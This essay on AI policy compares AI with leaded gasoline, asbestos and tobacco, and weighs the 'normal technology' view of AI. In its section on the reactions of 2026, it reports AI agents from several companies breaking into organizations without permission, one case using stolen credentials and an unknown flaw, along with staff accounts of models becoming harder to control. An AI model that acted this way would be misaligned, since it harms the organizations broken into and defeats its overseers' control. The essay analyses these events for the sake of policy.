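The histories of leaded gasoline, asbestos and tobacco show how often governments waited for proof of harm before acting, though not how likely an irreversible AI failure is. Robert Kehoe, who advised the makers of the lead additive, defended waiting for proof in 1925. If the harm were irreversible, governments following his rule would always act too late to prevent it.

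### Whether AI spreads slowly enough to manage

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people will have time to adapt to AI. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe it as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing a new method, building useful products and adopting those products, and argue that something slows each stage. If so, even a sudden advance in the laboratory would reach the rest of society gradually.

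Electricity is Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, factories gained little from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize their workers. AI seemed to be following a similar path in August 2024, when about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI but it took up at most 3.5 percent of working hours. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars, for example, took more than two decades to develop because their makers could not safely test them on a large scale all at once.

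Even if optimists are right that AI will be adopted slowly, that may not be enough to prevent harm. Cigarette smoking in the United States grew for six decades before the surgeon general's report of 1964, and governments made little use of that time.

A more important question is who notices when a product fails. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this failure to explain why hospitals are cautious about complex AI. Their reasoning works well here because the hospitals that used the tool could see it failing, but it works less well for products like leaded gasoline, which gave drivers a smoother engine while the lead harmed children near the road.

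Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes what they regard as the median outcome, which leaves open how much to spend on guarding against worse ones. They also expect the downsides of AI to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies. If so, leaded gasoline, asbestos and cigarettes belong among the technologies AI is compared with. An optimist who uses the essay to dismiss fears of extinction can't consistently exclude these slow hazards as too unlike AI.

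### Harms that might build up slowly

Dependence on AI companions could become a slow hazard of this kind. The harm could stay hidden because users enjoy the product, the effect on any one person may be small, and the company keeps the records of their conversations. But nobody has shown that companions make people lonelier over many years, and some users may be better off with one.

To measure the effects of AI companions, researchers would need to compare people who use them a lot with similar people who don't. This becomes harder as a product spreads. If almost every teenager talked to a companion every day, researchers could not find an unexposed group, just as Kehoe could not find one in his Mexican village.

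They would also face Fisher's objection in a new form, because loneliness may lead people to use AI companions rather than result from using them. Suppose heavy users were twice as likely as other people to be isolated. By Jerome Cornfield's argument about smoking, a hidden cause could fully explain this only if it were at least twice as common among heavy users as among other people. Earlier loneliness could easily be that much more common among heavy users. For smoking, the required ratio was much higher, and no known cause reached it.

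Unlike researchers who studied lead and cigarettes, those who study AI companions can ethically ask one randomly chosen group of adults to use a companion for a few weeks and another group not to. This kind of experiment could detect early effects much sooner than Herbert Needleman's study of milk teeth did for lead, though it would miss any harm that took years to appear.

### Companies that announce the danger

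The lead and tobacco companies told the public that their products were safe, but several leaders of AI companies have said the opposite. Shortly before he helped found OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. *Making Sense of the Death Race* contrasts this with bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Even Amodei's lower figure is 10,000 times as high, though it is a personal guess and the engineers' figure is a design standard.

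Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, thinks these warnings also serve the industry. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he argues that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and makes it seem that only the companies understand AI well enough to control it. He notes that in March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating an AI law, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but that none of them stopped work.

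His timing suggests a motive but doesn't prove one, and a warning that serves a company can still be true. People outside the companies had also warned of catastrophe for years. Kayser-Bril wrote in April 2026 that the executives relied more on images from films than on facts. That summer AI systems broke into several organizations without permission. The break-ins show that companies can lose control of their systems in less catastrophic ways, but not that AI could end civilization.

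His argument is stronger for gradual harms. He reports that in early 2026, at a trial over whether Meta and YouTube designed their products to be addictive, the companies' experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies. The tobacco industry made the same kind of argument. The trial was about social media, but it suggests that a technology company may speak openly about a future disaster and still dispute evidence of slow harm to its current customers.

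Amodei now wants binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes that American law require risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI improves. His reason, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), is that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. By contrast, the makers of the lead additive sued to stop the government's limits.

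Amodei also makes a promise like Kehoe's in 1925, which was to stop distribution if anyone showed an actual danger. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In both cases the company decides whether it has seen enough evidence to stop. The laws Amodei proposes would give part of that decision to someone else, but Congress has not passed them.

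The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence to set a good example, and that this pushes its rivals to race too. Iain Macleod's inaction on smoking showed that people can admit a danger without controlling it.

### The reactions of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI acknowledged the attack on July 21. On August 18, about five weeks after the break-in, it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath 2026) reports that it also moved resources to safety.

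Other companies then found similar cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on July 30 that Claude had broken into three organizations. Google's Gemini system had hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. In September OpenAI paused training again and held back a new model called GPT-6.1 Astra. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the second pause in three months.

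These events count against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI's risks will come mainly from deployment, when people put a system to use. Several of the break-ins happened while companies were still testing their systems, and slow adoption by customers does not protect against an accident inside a laboratory. However, the damage was limited and the companies had time to respond, as one would expect with a normal technology.

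The companies did not become steadily more cautious during the year. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which supports outside checks but is voluntary. OpenAI released two models on November 17. A week later, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relayed reports from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic that some unreleased models had become harder to control, but neither company announced a general halt.

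On November 30, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was at least six weeks and no incident prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. This is more encouraging than a reaction to an accident, because precaution was missing in the history of lead.

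But it is a modest precaution. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At double speed, a year's work takes 26 weeks, so a six-week delay gives back less than a quarter of the time saved. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days.

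Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company will decide for itself when its safety work is good enough. The blog does accept that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in its stock-market filing, where a false statement would be legally risky. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may not mean that investors did not mind the delay.

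The reactions of 2026 look very fast compared with the decades of delay over lead, asbestos and tobacco. But New York City also reacted quickly to the fatal poisoning of factory workers in 1924, banning leaded gasoline within days, and the response to lead in exhaust was still slow.

A fast reaction to a break-in is therefore weak evidence about harms that stay hidden. It does show that companies can stop training when they want to, and outside evaluators may learn things that help with other dangers. But according to UA.News, the mandatory tests Amodei proposes would focus on biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. An evaluator who looks only for those dangers could easily miss a slow change in how people think or live together.

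### Which causes of delay apply to AI

The table applies the seven causes of delay to two kinds of AI harm. The entries are judgments based on the evidence available in early December 2026.

| Cause of delay | Sudden failures, such as break-ins | Gradual harms, such as dependence on companions |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed or statistical harm | Mostly absent | Present if the harm is real |
| Research controlled by the seller | Partly present | Partly present |
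| Manufactured doubt | Mostly absent among the leading developers | Unknown |
| Burden of proof on the public | Mostly present | Mostly present |
| Profits, jobs and taxes | Present | Present |
| Victims with little power | Mostly absent so far | Present if the harm is real |
| Missing or unprofitable substitutes | Partly present | Unknown |

Companies still hold most of the evidence about their own AI systems, but METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Nobody had comparable access to the lead industry's research in the 1930s. The burden of proof also varies with the use. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American regulators supervise medical devices and that European law puts strict requirements on high-risk AI. For most other uses, a company can release a product before anyone has shown it is safe.

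The victims of the break-ins were organizations that could complain and hire lawyers, while a lonely teenager has much less power. An older, better-understood model can often substitute for a new one, but a company that offers only the older model may lose customers to its rivals.

Profits are the clearest cause of delay in both columns. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its investors expect new products. Competition between countries also contributes to delay. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Cigarette makers couldn't make that argument, though air forces had a similar reason to keep using leaded fuel during the Second World War.

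OpenAI says it paused work in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). It wants shared standards so that more careful companies don't fall behind. The American limits on lead solved this problem for refiners by applying to all of them. A national law could do the same for American AI companies, but it would not bind their competitors in China.
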